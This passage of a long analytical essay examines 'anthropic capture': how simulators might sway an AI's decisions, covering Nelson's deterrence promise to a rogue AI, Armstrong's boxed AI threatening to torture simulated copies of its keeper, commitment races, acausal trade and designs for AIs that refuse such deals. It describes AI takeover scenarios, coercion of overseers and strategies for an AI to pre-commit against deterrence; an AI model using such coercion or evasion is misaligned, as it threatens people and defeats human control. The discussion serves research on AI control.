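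Cooper and colleagues start from a result that Piccione and Rubinstein published in 1997, for problems in which the only things that depend on your decision are exact copies of you. In these problems, you should divide your credence in proportion to how many copies you expect to be in each situation. Cooper and colleagues call this rule Generalised Thirding, and it amounts to SIA. A follower of CDT who uses it, and who expects to follow the policy that is best in advance everywhere else, never has a reason to depart from that policy here. The budget calculation is an example, because CDT with SIA agrees there with the updateless target.

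Many predictors don't run exact copies of you, so Cooper and colleagues try to replace them with simulation-based predictors that would behave the same way. For example, a predictor that is right 75% of the time could be replaced with one that tosses a fair coin, simulates you on tails, and fills the box at random on heads. Under SIA, your credence that you are the simulation should then be 1/3, which is more than enough to justify taking one box.

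They prove that an exact replacement exists only if the predictor's probability of each action is a polynomial in your own probabilities that can be written without negative coefficients. If the dependence is merely continuous, meaning that small changes in your policy never make the prediction jump, simulations can approximate it as closely as you like. If it is also smooth enough to have a slope everywhere, you can construct beliefs that match it near whatever policy you expect to follow. With these beliefs, as with an exact replacement, CDT can stick to the policy that is best in advance.

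In the main example, Dorothea and her twin Theodora each decide whether to testify against the other. Theodora decides twice, with her memory erased in between, and counts as cooperating only if she stays silent both times. The chance that she stays silent on each occasion rises from 1/6 to 5/6 as Dorothea's chance of staying silent rises from 0 to 1. Dorothea can treat this as if Theodora ran three simulations of her each time and usually did what the majority did. That makes six simulations and one real Dorothea, so her credence that she is a simulation is 6/7.

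Dorothea's best policy is to stay silent about 88% of the time. A follower of CDT with these beliefs can stick to that policy, but it can also stick to never staying silent, or to staying silent about 36% of the time, which is the worst policy. If Dorothea expects the other versions of herself to choose badly, changing her own choice may not help.

A simulator could run into the same difficulty. Suppose it has a 1% chance of existing, runs two copies, and gives them 200 planets only if both comply. The original would lose one planet by complying. An updateless target complies, because the policy gains 2 − 0.99 planets in expectation. A target that follows CDT and SIA but expects its other copy to refuse expects to gain nothing by complying, so refusing is a stable policy for it. The simulator can avoid this by giving each copy 100 planets if that copy complies, whatever the other does.

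Cooper and colleagues also prove that in some cases CDT fails to recommend the best policy even if you think you may be simulated. In one such case, a predictor poisons a bottle of wine if there is any chance that you will drink it. You value drinking good wine at 1, leaving the bottle alone at 0 and drinking poison at −100. The best policy is never to drink. But if you expect to follow it, you believe that the wine is safe, so you would gain by drinking it if you are the real person. If you are part of the prediction, your choice makes no difference, since you expect the real you not to drink. CDT therefore advises drinking if you have any credence in being real.

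The proof covers every theory of self-locating belief that meets two conditions. First, if an exact copy of you might exist, you give some credence to being that copy, and you think that choosing an act makes the copy more likely to do it. Second, you give no credence to being in situations that never arise under your policy. Both conditions are hard to give up. The wine case is so difficult because the predictor's behaviour jumps from no poison when you are certain not to drink to certain poison when there is the slightest chance that you will.

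Another limit arises when an agent can't randomize independently of its simulation. Suppose you can buy one of two boxes for $1 or take neither. The predictor simulates you and puts $3 in whichever box the simulation didn't take, or in a random box if it took neither. If you and the simulation can toss separate coins, you should pick a box at random, for an average profit of 50 cents. If your coin always matches the simulation's, any box you buy will be empty, so the best policy is to take neither. But a follower of CDT who expects to take neither thinks each box has an even chance of holding $3, so it buys one. Changing its credence in being the simulation doesn't help, as long as it gives some credence to being real.

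These limits matter when a simulator reacts to the target's policy itself, for example by withholding the reward from any AI with the slightest chance of disobeying. They don't protect a target from a simulator that runs exact copies and rewards each copy for what it does.

### How much like you must the prediction be?

Cooper and colleagues suggest that you might reasonably think you could be the prediction even if the predictor doesn't simulate you. If something is certain to act exactly as you do, perhaps you should treat it as a copy of you. If so, a simulator could influence an agent that follows CDT with little compute, by predicting the agent's actions without simulating it.

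Neal (2026) disagrees in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*. He argues that the right choice in Newcomb's problem depends on how the predictor works, and that CDT gives the right answer once you know. Predictors that sort people into categories could exist today. In one of his examples, Norwegians and Italians settled a town, and a predictor that is right 80% of the time might be using church membership lists, library records or restaurant orders. EDT recommends taking one box here, as it does for any accuracy above 50.05%. But a predictor that uses such records is plainly not simulating you, so your choice has no effect on the boxes, and Neal thinks you should take both.

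Neal argues that near-perfect accuracy, such as 99.99%, would require the predictor to simulate your thoughts in detail. A passing memory or a broken pencil could change someone's mind, and sorting people into categories wouldn't capture that. He assumes that a simulation this detailed would be conscious, so you couldn't tell whether you were the simulation. CDT then recommends taking one box, with an advantage of $499,500 whatever the predictor's accuracy, because this figure includes only what your own choice causes. Under EDT, the advantage is $999,000 multiplied by the accuracy, since taking one box is also evidence that the other version of you will take one.

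If Neal is right, the strongest intuition in favour of EDT, that you should take one box when the predictor is almost never wrong, doesn't count against CDT. What a simulator has to build then depends on how its target makes decisions. An agent that follows EDT may respond to anyone who can predict it fairly well, while one that follows CDT responds only to someone who runs a simulation that the agent might itself be.

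Neal defends the assumption that the copy would care about the original, which the forum post left open. He argues that a simulated person has almost the same thoughts as the real one and can never rule out being the real one, so it would be bizarre to have no sympathy for the real one. He also doubts that such indifference is coherent. Who you are changes from minute to minute, so someone who cared only about "me" in that narrow sense would have no reason to care about their own future. Dr. Evil is indifferent to his duplicates in this way. If Neal's argument persuaded him to care about Dup, he would surrender under any of the three theories. But people can care about their own future because it continues their life, and a duplicate on another world doesn't continue it. Neal's argument therefore makes indifference to one's copies look odd but doesn't show that it is irrational.

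He also gives a reason not to treat all the copies as one person making one choice. Suppose the predictor runs three simulations and goes by the majority, and each version of you can randomize independently. The best policy is to take one box with about 99.98% probability. A single simulation that takes both boxes won't change the majority, and the real you will occasionally get an extra $1,000. The average gain over always taking one box is only eight cents, but it exists because different versions of you can choose differently.

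Neal doesn't think it is clear that his conclusions about the right decision for a human also hold for an AI. A program on a digital computer is easy to copy, and in an artificial environment a predictor could run the copy first and predict the original perfectly. One reason for his caution is that two identical runs of the same program might be two conscious beings or only one.

For a target with a linear goal, the budget result holds on either view. If a thousand identical runs count as one observer, then under SIA the target's credence that it is simulated is q, as it would be with a single copy. But its choice is now made in all thousand runs, so complying earns the whole of B rather than a thousandth of it. The target complies when qB > (1 − q)c, and the simulators must still give up more than 99 planets to gain one.

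## Threats, offers and the policy of ignoring simulators

The calculations so far treated the simulator's behavior as fixed. But a simulator decides what to promise or threaten partly by predicting how the target will react, so a target with the right policy may never face some threats that would work on others.

### The boxed AI

In a 2010 thought experiment by Stuart Armstrong, a keeper has shut a superintelligent AI in a box, where it can only compute and talk to him. As *The Hour I First Believed* retells it, the AI says it is simulating a million conscious copies of the keeper and will torture them unless he lets it out. He answers that he doesn't care about copies. The AI then says that it started the simulations five minutes ago and that all the copies are hearing the same message.

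If the keeper believes the AI and accepts Elga's indifference principle, his credence that he is the original should be one in 1,000,001. The principle applies because the copies are in his own world. A copy has no real AI to release, so it avoids torture and loses nothing by opening its simulated box.

The keeper may still have good reason to keep the box closed. Suppose the AI would kill all eight billion people on Earth if it got out, and he considers each death as bad as his own torture. Opening the box carries a one-in-a-million chance of eight billion deaths, so the expected harm is equivalent to about 8,000 tortures. The expected harm from refusing is about one torture. The AI could respond by threatening something worse or by making more copies. With eight billion copies, the two expected harms would be about equal.

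The keeper also has practical reasons for doubt. He can't check that the copies exist, whereas Dr. Evil knew that the Philosophy Defense Force never lied. It is unclear how an AI that has only exchanged text with him could have learned enough to copy his mind, or how a computer in a box could run a million such copies at once.

Even if the threat is real, the keeper could have resolved before he took the job to switch the AI off as soon as it made one. If he did, an AI that can simulate him well enough to make him doubt that he is the real keeper can also predict that he will switch it off, so it has nothing to gain from the threat.

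For example, suppose the keeper loses 10 units of utility by giving in and 100 by suffering the threatened harm. Once the threat arrives, giving in looks better. But suppose the AI always threatens keepers who would give in, and threatens keepers who would refuse only with probability e, by mistake or out of spite. A keeper with a policy of giving in then loses 10, and a keeper with a policy of refusing loses 100e on average. Refusing is the better policy if e is below 10%.

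An updateless keeper would stick to that policy when the threat came. A keeper who follows CDT might too, if he cares about the original keeper. The AI may have tested the threat on a simulated keeper before using it, and he could be that simulation. If so, his refusal stops the AI from threatening the original, much as a simulated choice determines whether the predictor fills the box in Newcomb's problem.

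Testing can also help the AI. It could try a huge number of messages on simulated keepers until one worked. A resolution about threats gives no protection against a message that persuades the keeper in some other way.

### Telling a threat from an offer

A keeper who refused every proposal would also lose some good deals. To separate offers from threats, we need a baseline, which is what the simulator would do if it could not influence the target. Let u₀ be how well the target does at that baseline. Then:

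- a proposal is an offer if complying leaves the target better off than u₀ and refusing leaves it at u₀;
- a proposal is a threat if refusing leaves the target worse off than u₀.

The boxed AI is making a threat, assuming it would have no reason to torture copies of the keeper if it couldn't influence him. Some proposals combine a threat with an offer. The Philosophy Defense Force wouldn't have made Dup at all if it had no hope of influencing Dr. Evil, so its message includes a threat if torture is worse than never existing.

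Nelson's promise is harder to classify, but by this definition it is an offer. It sounds like a threat because he described shutting down a badly behaved copy as a punishment. Without his scheme, though, nobody in the friendly future would run the copy or finish the rogue AI's calculation C. Shutting the copy down just returns the AI to that baseline, while letting the copy finish C leaves the AI better off.

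Similarly, a paperclip maximizer that counts only the paperclips left at the end of time loses nothing if someone makes a paperclip and then melts it, but loses one if someone melts a paperclip that already existed.

Whether a proposal is a threat or an offer depends on the baseline. If people in the friendly future were going to run the copy anyway, for research, and would have let it finish C, then telling the AI that they will stop the copy if it attacks is a threat. The classification can also depend on the AI's goal. An AI that thinks deleting an instance of itself is worse than never creating one would be worse off than at u₀ if the person created a copy and deleted it.

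Another test is whether the target would be better off if the simulator knew in advance that the target would refuse. The keeper would be better off, because the AI would have no reason to threaten him. Nelson's rogue AI would not, because nobody would run the copy and C would remain unfinished in the friendly future. The two tests agree as long as a simulator that expects a refusal goes back to its baseline.

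Both tests depend on the simulator's motives. If a simulator tortures copies because it enjoys doing so, torture is the baseline, and a proposal to stop if the target complies is an offer. If it began the torture to make the target comply, the same proposal is part of a threat. The target sees the same conduct in both cases, so a simulator that wants compliance has a reason to pretend that it would have tortured the copies anyway.

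Nelson saw that his own scheme might run into this problem. In *Things that could go wrong (version 2)* (2012), he noted that an AI might regard deterrence as "coercion" and have a policy of ignoring it or retaliating. If Nelson's promise is really an offer, an AI would be worse off for following that policy.

### Refusing before looking at the world

In an online discussion of Nelson's proposal, one commenter argued that a rogue AI could defeat it by changing itself, before it first looks at the outside world, so that it can't understand threats of this kind. When the person in 2050 recreates the AI, the copy makes the same change. So although the person made the promise in 2007, long before the AI existed, the copy has committed itself before it can learn of the promise.

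Another participant worked out when the AI would benefit from this. The calculation uses three of the AI's own estimates:

- Pb is its chance of finishing C if it turns the Earth into computing hardware;
- Pg is its chance of finishing C if it spares the Earth;
- Pn is its credence that it is not in a simulation.

An AI that ignores the promise finishes C with probability Pb if it is in base reality, and never finishes if it is a copy. Its overall chance is Pb × Pn. An AI that takes the promise seriously spares the Earth and finishes with probability Pg. So it should ignore the promise if

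Pb × Pn > Pg.

The earlier figures for Nelson's rogue AI were 99% for Pb and 90% for Pg. If Pn is 95%, the AI has a 94% chance of finishing if it ignores the promise, so it should ignore the promise. If Pn is 80%, that chance falls to 79%, so it should spare the Earth. The two choices give equal chances when the AI's credence that it is simulated is about 9%. The earlier threshold was 8% because a copy that spared humanity was certain to finish, while here its chance is only Pg.

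The AI has to estimate Pn before it has any evidence about the world, but waiting wouldn't help if the simulation is perfect.

So far, the commitment has gained the AI nothing, because an AI that read the promise without committing first and made the same estimates would make the same choice. Committing early is useful only if the simulator reacts to the commitment.

In the version where people would run the copy anyway and are threatening to stop it, an AI that ignores the threat has a 79% chance of finishing if Pn is 80% and they carry out the threat. But if they predict that the AI will ignore the threat, they may see no point in making it and let the copy run. Assuming a copy left alone has the same 99% chance of finishing as the original, the AI's overall chance is then 0.99 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.2 = 99%. That is higher than the 90% it would get by sparing the Earth, so ignoring the threat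 becomes the better choice, whatever the value of Pn.

The result does not reverse for Nelson's actual promise, at least for an AI that judges its policies in advance and cares whether C gets finished in either future. If the person predicts a refusal and drops the plan, no copy runs, C goes unfinished in the friendly future, and the AI's overall chance stays at 79%. An AI that makes itself unable to respond to simulators protects itself from threats but also gives up offers it would have wanted.

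### The contest to commit first

A simulator can respond to the AI's commitment by committing to stop every copy that attacks, including copies that made themselves unable to understand the threat. If the AI expects this, it may decide not to change itself in this way. The table gives the AI's chance of finishing C when people would have run the copy anyway and Pn is 80%.

| Simulators' policy | AI always ignores threats | AI gives in to threats |
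|---|---|---|
| Carry out the threat whatever the AI's policy | 79% | 90% |
| Threaten only an AI that would give in | 99% | 90% |

The AI does better by always ignoring threats if it thinks the simulators are more than about 55% likely to have the more flexible policy. Each side wants to convince the other that its own policy is inflexible. If both commit to inflexible policies, the simulators lose their research and the AI loses its copy's calculation.

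It is unclear what "first" means here, because the two sides are in different possible futures and have no shared timeline. The person in 2050 can recreate the AI's commitment by running the AI from the start, and the AI can learn of the person's commitment by reading the internet. The advantage goes to the side whose commitment the other treats as settled when it decides.

A target might therefore try not to find out what the simulator has committed to. If a keeper refuses to read the boxed AI's proof that it will carry out its threat, the AI seems to have nothing to gain from threatening him. The AI could answer that it has also committed to torturing keepers who won't read the proof. But the keeper would need evidence to believe that, and he can refuse to look at it too.

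Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, considers this kind of contest among agents he calls consequentialists, which choose only by expected consequences and don't care whether someone's past malice produced the options they now face. He argues that such agents may want to commit as soon as possible, but that committing too soon can be disastrous. An AI that commits before it looks at the world runs this risk, because it can't yet know whether its simulators will make threats or offers.

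*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, took a more optimistic view. It argued that an agent can resist this kind of influence by not simulating the other side until it has made its own commitment. In April 2025, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument and fell back on a weaker claim, that the proposed solution might still prevent a disaster if the two sides' commitments conflict only slightly. That would help two parties dividing a hundred planets who have each insisted on 52, but it would not help much if one side has committed to taking over the Earth and the other to preventing it.

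### Why would the simulator pay?

All this assumes that the simulator will do what it says. But the simulator benefits from what the target expects, and running the simulation adds nothing to that benefit. If the simulator could make the target expect a reward without giving one, it would get the same concession using fewer resources.

Nelson's own scheme has this weakness, since the danger would be over by the time anyone had to keep the promise. In his 2012 list, he called this a "credibility gap" and added that people might fulfil a vague promise in some trivial, convenient way that had no effect on the AI's incentives.

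Lack of resources isn't the main obstacle to making such offers. Nelson's Open Promise of 2007, which left the details for an AI to work out later, covered only plans that would use about a hundred-thousandth of humanity's resources or less. A plan also had to improve humanity's prospects by at least one part in a hundred thousand, such as by lowering its chance of destruction from 50% to 49.9995%. If humanity can reach a hundred billion billion planets, a hundred-thousandth of them is a million billion. By the earlier calculation, simulators with a 1% chance of existing need to offer a paperclip maximizer only slightly more than 99 planets for it to give up one.

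Reputation can give a simulator a reason to follow through on a threat or offer if it will deal again with someone who saw what it did. A boxed AI with many keepers might carry out a threat against one to frighten the others. The rogue AI in Nelson's scheme can't see what happens in the friendly future, so the people there have no reputation with it to protect. They may want to keep their promises to protect their reputations with each other, but a token effort might be enough for that.

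Prediction is a better reason. *The Hour I First Believed* explains acausal trade, an exchange between parties who can't communicate, with the example of two people in separate rooms. They are playing a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. Each can consult a perfect simulation of the other's brain and see that the other would accept a deal to cooperate and stick to it, so neither needs to trust the other.

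The prediction doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose the friendly future and the rogue future are equally likely, and that keeping the promise would cost a hundred-thousandth of humanity's resources. Suppose also that people value the Earth's survival in the rogue future as much as a tenth of those resources. The rogue AI spares the Earth if it predicts that they would keep the promise, and its prediction is right with probability r. Keeping the promise raises the chance that the AI spares the Earth from 1 − r to r, so it is the better policy when

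(2r − 1) × 0.1 > 0.00001,

which is true when r is above 50.005%. This is a calculation about the best policy before anyone knows which future will happen. Once people know that they are in the friendly one, those who follow CDT will see no benefit in paying.

Armstrong (2017), in *Acausal trade*, argues that an agent does not profit from joining such a bargain too late. His example has the same structure as the earlier coin toss with the £10,000 prize. An agent that expects such bets should make itself into one that pays, but if it first hears of the bet after the coin has landed against it, it gains nothing by paying. Armstrong likens such agreements with agents who might never have existed to insurance sold too late.

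This objection would apply to people in 2050 who had never considered the matter. Nelson tried to avoid it by making his promise in 2007, when both futures were still possible. That works only if a promise can bind someone decades later. Armstrong also makes an exception for an agent that is unsure whether it is the simulation, since it may still benefit from agreeing. Anthropic capture relies on that exception, so his argument gives the simulator more reason to back out than it gives the target.

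People could solve this problem by building a binding commitment into the friendly AI before they knew whether things would go well. Nelson also thought that a friendly AI might follow a decision theory that led it to run the simulations without any promise, even if people at the time didn't want it to.

People may be right not to make a commitment strong enough to be credible. A copy of a rogue AI might escape while being run, and a later society might consider it wrong to create a mind for this purpose. The Open Promise excuses people from anything they consider blatantly unethical, which makes it easier to give but also lets them avoid keeping it. Committing to a threat is harder to justify than committing to an offer, because a simulator that has bound itself to torture copies must do so even when the threat has failed. An AI should therefore find a decent simulator's offers easier to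 believe than its threats.

### Armstrong's agents that turn deals down

Armstrong has also looked for ways to build AIs that ignore such deals. Several of his safety ideas depend on AIs working against each other, and acausal trade could let them cooperate instead.

*Acausal trade barriers* describes two AIs that can't affect each other. Clippy wants paperclips and Stapley wants staples. Each can make either one of the item it wants or ten of the item the other wants. They reason identically, so they will make the same choice. Each gets ten of the item it wants if both cooperate and only one if neither does, so both cooperate.

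Armstrong stops them by changing what they value. Let X be the event that turns Clippy on, which is almost certain to happen. If p is the number of paperclips, Clippy's new goal is to maximize

p − E(p | not X),

where the second term is the number of paperclips to expect if nobody had turned Clippy on. Armstrong changes Stapley's goal in the same way. If both cooperate, Clippy gets ten paperclips. But Stapley can't tell whether Clippy is on, so it would have made them anyway, and Clippy's score is 10 − 10 = 0. If both refuse, Clippy makes one paperclip that wouldn't otherwise exist, and its score is 1 − 0 = 1. Both now refuse.

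Commenters pointed out that the method could fail if Clippy replaced other makers of paperclips with its own subagents, so that their output counted as its own effect. The method also fails against a trading partner that can check whether Clippy is on, because the partner's paperclips then depend on X.

A simulator is such a partner. Suppose it gives a copy ten planets for complying. If nobody had turned the copy on, it couldn't have complied and would have received no reward, so the term to subtract is zero and the copy scores the full ten planets. Armstrong recognized that his barrier doesn't stop simulators from influencing an AI that may be inside their simulation.

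He therefore suggested making the AI care less about simulated worlds. Its designers would multiply the value of each outcome by a factor r(w), which is close to 1 if world w looks realistic and much lower if it seems simulated or full of miracles. If the AI can't change r(w), this has the same effect as lowering its initial credence in simulations. In the earlier planet example, an AI with a 20% credence in being a copy expected to gain two planets and lose 0.8 by sparing humanity. If r(w) is 0.01 for simulated worlds, the expected gain falls to 0.02 planets, which is below the expected loss, so the AI refuses to spare humanity.

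With this protection, an AI that really is in a simulation will neglect most of what it could achieve there. A simulator can also overcome the discount by offering a larger reward. If the reward is a thousand planets instead of ten, the expected gain is back to two, so Armstrong prefers goals with an upper limit that is fairly easy to approach. Another difficulty is that a copy in Nelson's friendly future would be part of a perfectly realistic universe, with real planets as its reward. The discount would have to depend on where the AI is in that universe, not just on what the universe is like.

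Another of Armstrong's designs changes how the AI decides. He developed it for Oracles, AIs that only answer questions, because two Oracles might cooperate to send their users dangerous messages. Making one of them follow CDT wouldn't prevent this, because the other could commit to its part of the plan first and give the CDT Oracle a reason to join in. Armstrong's Oracle starts by assuming that it and everything that reasons like it will give some harmless default answer. It works out how the rest of the world would respond, then chooses its own best answer as if that choice affected nothing else, so another Oracle gains nothing by offering it a deal.

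Armstrong acknowledges the drawbacks. An opponent could pretend that it will send the dangerous message whatever happens, so the Oracle must be able to recognize a bluff. The Oracle also takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem and betrays an exact copy of itself in a prisoner's dilemma. Both are bad results by its own standards, so it has a reason to build a successor that reasons differently.

Simulation is the most serious problem for this design too. If the Oracle doesn't know which copy it is, it may consider what would be best for all its copies to do, and simulators could then influence it again. Armstrong would tell it that it is the Oracle in a particular box, and that it should act as if it were there even if it isn't. One commenter objected that a distant superintelligence could give its simulated Oracles the same instruction and training data, so the words "this box" wouldn't identify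 the real box.

Armstrong replied that designers could have the Oracle give zero probability to worlds in which another AI is simulating it. He admitted that this wouldn't work against a superintelligence able to simulate the whole reachable universe. The designers would also have to build in the zero probability before training the Oracle, and it isn't clear how they could do that with an AI that learns its view of the world from data.

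The same certainty that protects an AI from hostile simulators would also prevent anyone from using Nelson's method to make it spare humanity.

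## Simulators who want different things

Elga worried about a "brain race" between two simulators with opposite demands, in which Dr. Evil and the PDF could each keep adding brains in vats to change who Dr. Evil thinks he is. If Dr. Evil has 300 brains that face torture if they surrender, and the PDF has only its one duplicate, he should be about 0.3% confident that he is the duplicate, and should refuse to surrender. If the PDF then raises its total to 3,000 brains, he should be about 91% confident that he is one of those, and should surrender.

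### Bidding for the same target

Two simulators can also compete by raising their rewards. For example, an AI that values every planet equally is about to take over the Earth. There is a 1% chance that preservers run its world and reward their copies of the AI for sparing humanity, and another 1% chance that opponents run it and reward their copies for attacking. Otherwise the AI is the original, and it loses one planet by sparing humanity.

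For a target with a linear goal, only each side's total reward matters, however many copies it runs. Write q₁ and B₁ for the preservers' probability and total reward, q₂ and B₂ for the opponents', and c for what the original loses. The AI spares humanity when

q₁B₁ > q₂B₂ + (1 − q₁ − q₂)c.

The table shows what happens as the two sides raise their offers. The figures for attacking include the planet that the original keeps.

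| Preservers' offer | Opponents' offer | Expected value of sparing | Expected value of attacking | The AI's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 planets | None | 2 planets | 0.98 planets | Spare |
| 200 planets | 150 planets | 2 planets | 2.48 planets | Attack |
| 300 planets | 150 planets | 3 planets | 2.48 planets | Spare |
| 300 planets | 250 planets | 3 planets | 3.48 planets | Attack |
| 1,000 planets | 850 planets | 10 planets | 9.48 planets | Spare |

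The AI weighs each side's reward by the probability that the side exists, so a side that is half as likely to exist must offer twice as much to have the same influence. The opponents also have a 98-planet advantage, because the AI would attack if nobody offered it a reward. In the last row, the AI makes the same choice as in the first, but the preservers owe it five times as much. The opponents owe nothing because the copies of the AI in their simulations spared humanity, but they still used resources to run those simulations.

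If the AI only wants to survive, and follows CDT and SIA, the contest is closer to Elga's brain race. Each side gains influence by running more copies, and both use resources to run them, whoever wins. If both go from a thousand copies to a million, each side runs a thousand times as many simulations, but the AI's decision stays the same.

A 2025 forum post, *Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations*, gives a reason to expect that few others will compete with humans to influence an AI at first. Distant agents might want to bribe an AI that follows CDT, and might be able to offer it more than humanity can. But they have no motive to deliver the bribe unless the AI can check whether they did, which would require simulating them. The post argues that an AI following CDT has no reason to start doing that. Humans have an advantage because the AI can read their promise in the records of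 its own world. The argument is weaker against Bostrom's anonymous simulators, whose influence depends only on what the AI guesses about them.

### When the target simulates itself

In the brain race, Dr. Evil is both the target and one of the simulators. In *Things that could go wrong*, Nelson listed a similar tactic, in which a rogue AI makes many simulated copies of itself. The AI could resolve to run copies of its younger self after taking over, and to reward the copies that ignored everyone else's demands.

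An AI that wants only to survive may need relatively few copies for this defence. Suppose it follows CDT and SIA and thinks there is a 1% chance that outside simulators are running 1,000 copies of it, each of which survives only if it spares humanity. In the other 99%, it is the original or one of the copies that the original will run, and those copies survive only if they attack. The outside copies have a weight of 0.01 × 1,000 = 10. Eleven of the AI's own copies have a weight of 0.99 × 11 = 10.89, so attacking is the better choice. The outside simulators would have to run 99 more copies to offset each one that the AI adds.

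A paperclip maximizer gains nothing from this defence. Any planets it gives its copies come from its own, so the total number of planets making paperclips stays the same. The outside simulators' offer is still worth as much to it as before.

The AI also has to believe that it will keep its own promise, even though, like the people in Nelson's scheme, it will no longer need the copies once the danger has passed. The copies would have to read about the outside simulators' offer, because otherwise the original could tell from having read about it that it wasn't a copy.

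An anonymous referee objected that if Dr. Evil trusts his memory of making the brains, he should also trust that he is the man who made them. Elga replied that this memory, like Dr. Evil's others, shows what Dr. Evil did but not who is remembering it.

Deciding to simulate yourself can also change what you should believe about your situation. Greene's *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science* shows this with Margaret, a computer scientist who writes a program that will run millions of simulations of her past life. To prevent simulations within simulations, the program terminates any simulation in which the simulated Margaret decides to run it. Greene values running the program at +1 if Margaret is in base reality and −1 if she is in a simulation, and not running it at 0.

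If Margaret expects to run the program, she should think that she is almost certainly one of the simulated Margarets and that running it will kill her. If she expects not to run it, she should think that there are no simulations and that running it would be safe. Under EDT, she should not run it. Under CDT, she should run it only while she thinks termination is less than 50% likely, but that probability changes as she makes up her mind, so some causal decision theorists hold that CDT has no stable recommendation for her.

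An AI that planned to simulate itself would have the same difficulty if it intended to shut down any copy that started its own simulations. It could avoid this by letting those copies survive, but it would then have to limit how much computing they did.

### A simulator behind every demand

Greene credits Denis Diderot with the well-known reply to Pascal's Wager that there may be more than one god. Anthropic capture faces a similar objection. For any simulator who would reward an AI for sparing humanity, the AI can imagine another who would reward it for doing the opposite, so the incentives may cancel out.

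A commenter on *Karma Tests*, evidently Matolcsi himself, thinks this is a problem for every proposal of this type. He asks how an AI could know that its simulators are humans who want it to protect humans. The simulators might care about octopuses, or be crystal people who hate to see anyone break rocks in other universes.

Simulators who want something unrelated are a much smaller problem than simulators who want the opposite. Suppose an AI with a linear goal thinks it has a 1% chance of being simulated, and that the original, unsimulated AI would lose one planet by sparing humanity. The table shows what share of its possible simulators must want it to spare humanity before it does so, assuming all those who care either way would offer the same total reward.

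| Total reward | Share needed if the rest want it to attack | Share needed if the rest don't care |
|---|---|---|
| 200 planets | 75% | 50% |
| 2,000 planets | 52% | 5% |
| 20,000 planets | 50.2% | 0.5% |

A big enough reward makes up for how few simulators want humanity spared if the others are indifferent, but if the others want an attack, no reward is big enough unless the simulators who favour humanity are in the majority.

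Greene argues that the many-gods reply is so strong against Pascal because Pascal relied on an infinite reward. Any rival god who offers an infinite reward matters just as much, however unlikely. With finite rewards, a simulator who is a thousand times less likely counts for a thousandth as much, and the dispute becomes an ordinary question of evidence. Greene makes this point to defend a different argument about simulators, but it applies equally to capture.

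The AI may have several reasons to expect one kind of simulator more than the other, in which case the incentives would not cancel exactly. Simulating an AI takes resources, so the AI can ask who would benefit from doing it. Simulators who want it to attack humanity don't need to reward it for what it would do anyway, unless they expect someone else to reward it for stopping. People who nearly lost their world to such an AI have an obvious reason to simulate it, while the crystal people would have to single it out from everything else that might break a rock. A promise like Nelson's is further evidence about which simulators to expect, because it specifies who they are and how they want the AI to behave.

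Many demands are also compatible. *Karma Tests* suggests that an unsure AI could be kind to humans, octopuses and insects at once, because it could reach about 10²² stars. Matolcsi replies that there is room for humans and mosquitoes, but room soon runs out if rocks count as agents or if the AI must also create beings who don't yet exist.

### Guessing at simulators' purposes

Most attempts to work out what simulators want start with the simulations people already make. The economist Robin Hanson took this approach in *How To Live In A Simulation* (2001), when he considered how people should live if they might be simulated. He thought our descendants would run some simulations for research, but perhaps the vast majority for entertainment.

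One of his examples is a simulated party at the turn of the millennium, created for a single guest from the future. The simulation may end when the guest gets bored. If the guest goes for a walk, the program may erase the people at the party and replace them with people in the street. A simulated partygoer who knew this would try to keep everyone amused and wouldn't save for retirement.

Nobody knows that they are in that particular simulation, so Hanson looked for advice that would hold on average across many kinds of simulation. He concluded that people should live more for today, because most simulations probably end early, and care less about others, because distant people may be crude imitations. He also advised people to be entertaining, try to take part in pivotal events, and keep famous people happy, since visitors from the future may be playing them.

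Most of Hanson's simulators aren't trying to influence anyone, but his advice would still change the behaviour of people in base reality who followed it. His essay comes closest to deliberate capture when he considers descendants who "like to play a moral God" and reward people for living well. He says we would then have to work out what morality such descendants share, and doubts that it would emphasise humility much.

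In a mailing-list reply in March 2001, Hanson quoted Hal Finney, who counted 21 "ifs" in the essay and objected that everything depended on what the simulators wanted. In another exchange that Hanson quoted that month, Mark Walker pointed out that some experimenters might want subjects who were unaware of the simulation. If they shut down simulations whose inhabitants discovered the truth, people should act as if they were not simulated. Bostrom (2025), in *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, says that Hanson's considerations may be sound but are quite weak, and that others partly counterbalance them. He recommends brushing your teeth and being kind to people and animals, as you would anyway. But he thinks it plausible that considerations about simulation will affect what a superintelligence does.

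Greene also reasons from present practice but reaches different conclusions. Someone who wants to experience the First World War needs only one or a few simulations of it, while a researcher who wants to know what caused the war needs a great many, with different starting conditions. Greene therefore thinks we are at least as likely to be in a research simulation as in one made for entertainment.

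Greene argues that researchers would have reason to end a simulation whose inhabitants started running their own, just as programmers today usually terminate a program that gets stuck in a loop or uses up the computer's resources. Altering the inhabitants instead, so that they no longer wanted to run simulations, would spoil the results. If he is right, simulated people should avoid creating simulations of their ancestors, a rule unrelated to being entertaining or kind. Simulators might move everyone to a paradise afterwards, but Greene compares this hope to speculative theology, because we can't predict the moral beliefs of such distant people.

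Turchin and colleagues list possible purposes for running simulations and guess how many simulations each would require. An AI's developers might run tens to thousands to test it safely. An AI might simulate its owners a similar number of times to blackmail them. Deterring every possible hostile AI by Nelson's method might take trillions of simulations. Other simulators might want to estimate how often civilizations destroy themselves, bring back the dead, or amuse themselves.

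Turchin and colleagues also list a benevolent version of the brain race, in which an AI runs enormous numbers of happy simulated lives so that most observers are beyond the reach of cruel AIs. Their guesses about numbers are rough, and they call their conclusions tentative.

Turchin and colleagues also suggest that an observer's own situation is evidence of the simulation's purpose. Someone with an adventurous life has more reason to suspect entertainment, and someone close to the creation of the first superintelligent AI has more reason to suspect a simulation of that event. The AI would be at the centre of it, which narrows down its likely simulators much more than a typical human's life does, but the AI still couldn't infer from this how to behave. Researchers studying how AIs turn out may not reward anything, while people using Nelson's method would reward restraint. Turchin and colleagues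 expect that the fate of a hostile AI in such a simulation would depend on the outcome of an "acausal war" between different possible AIs.

### Would simulators agree on rules?

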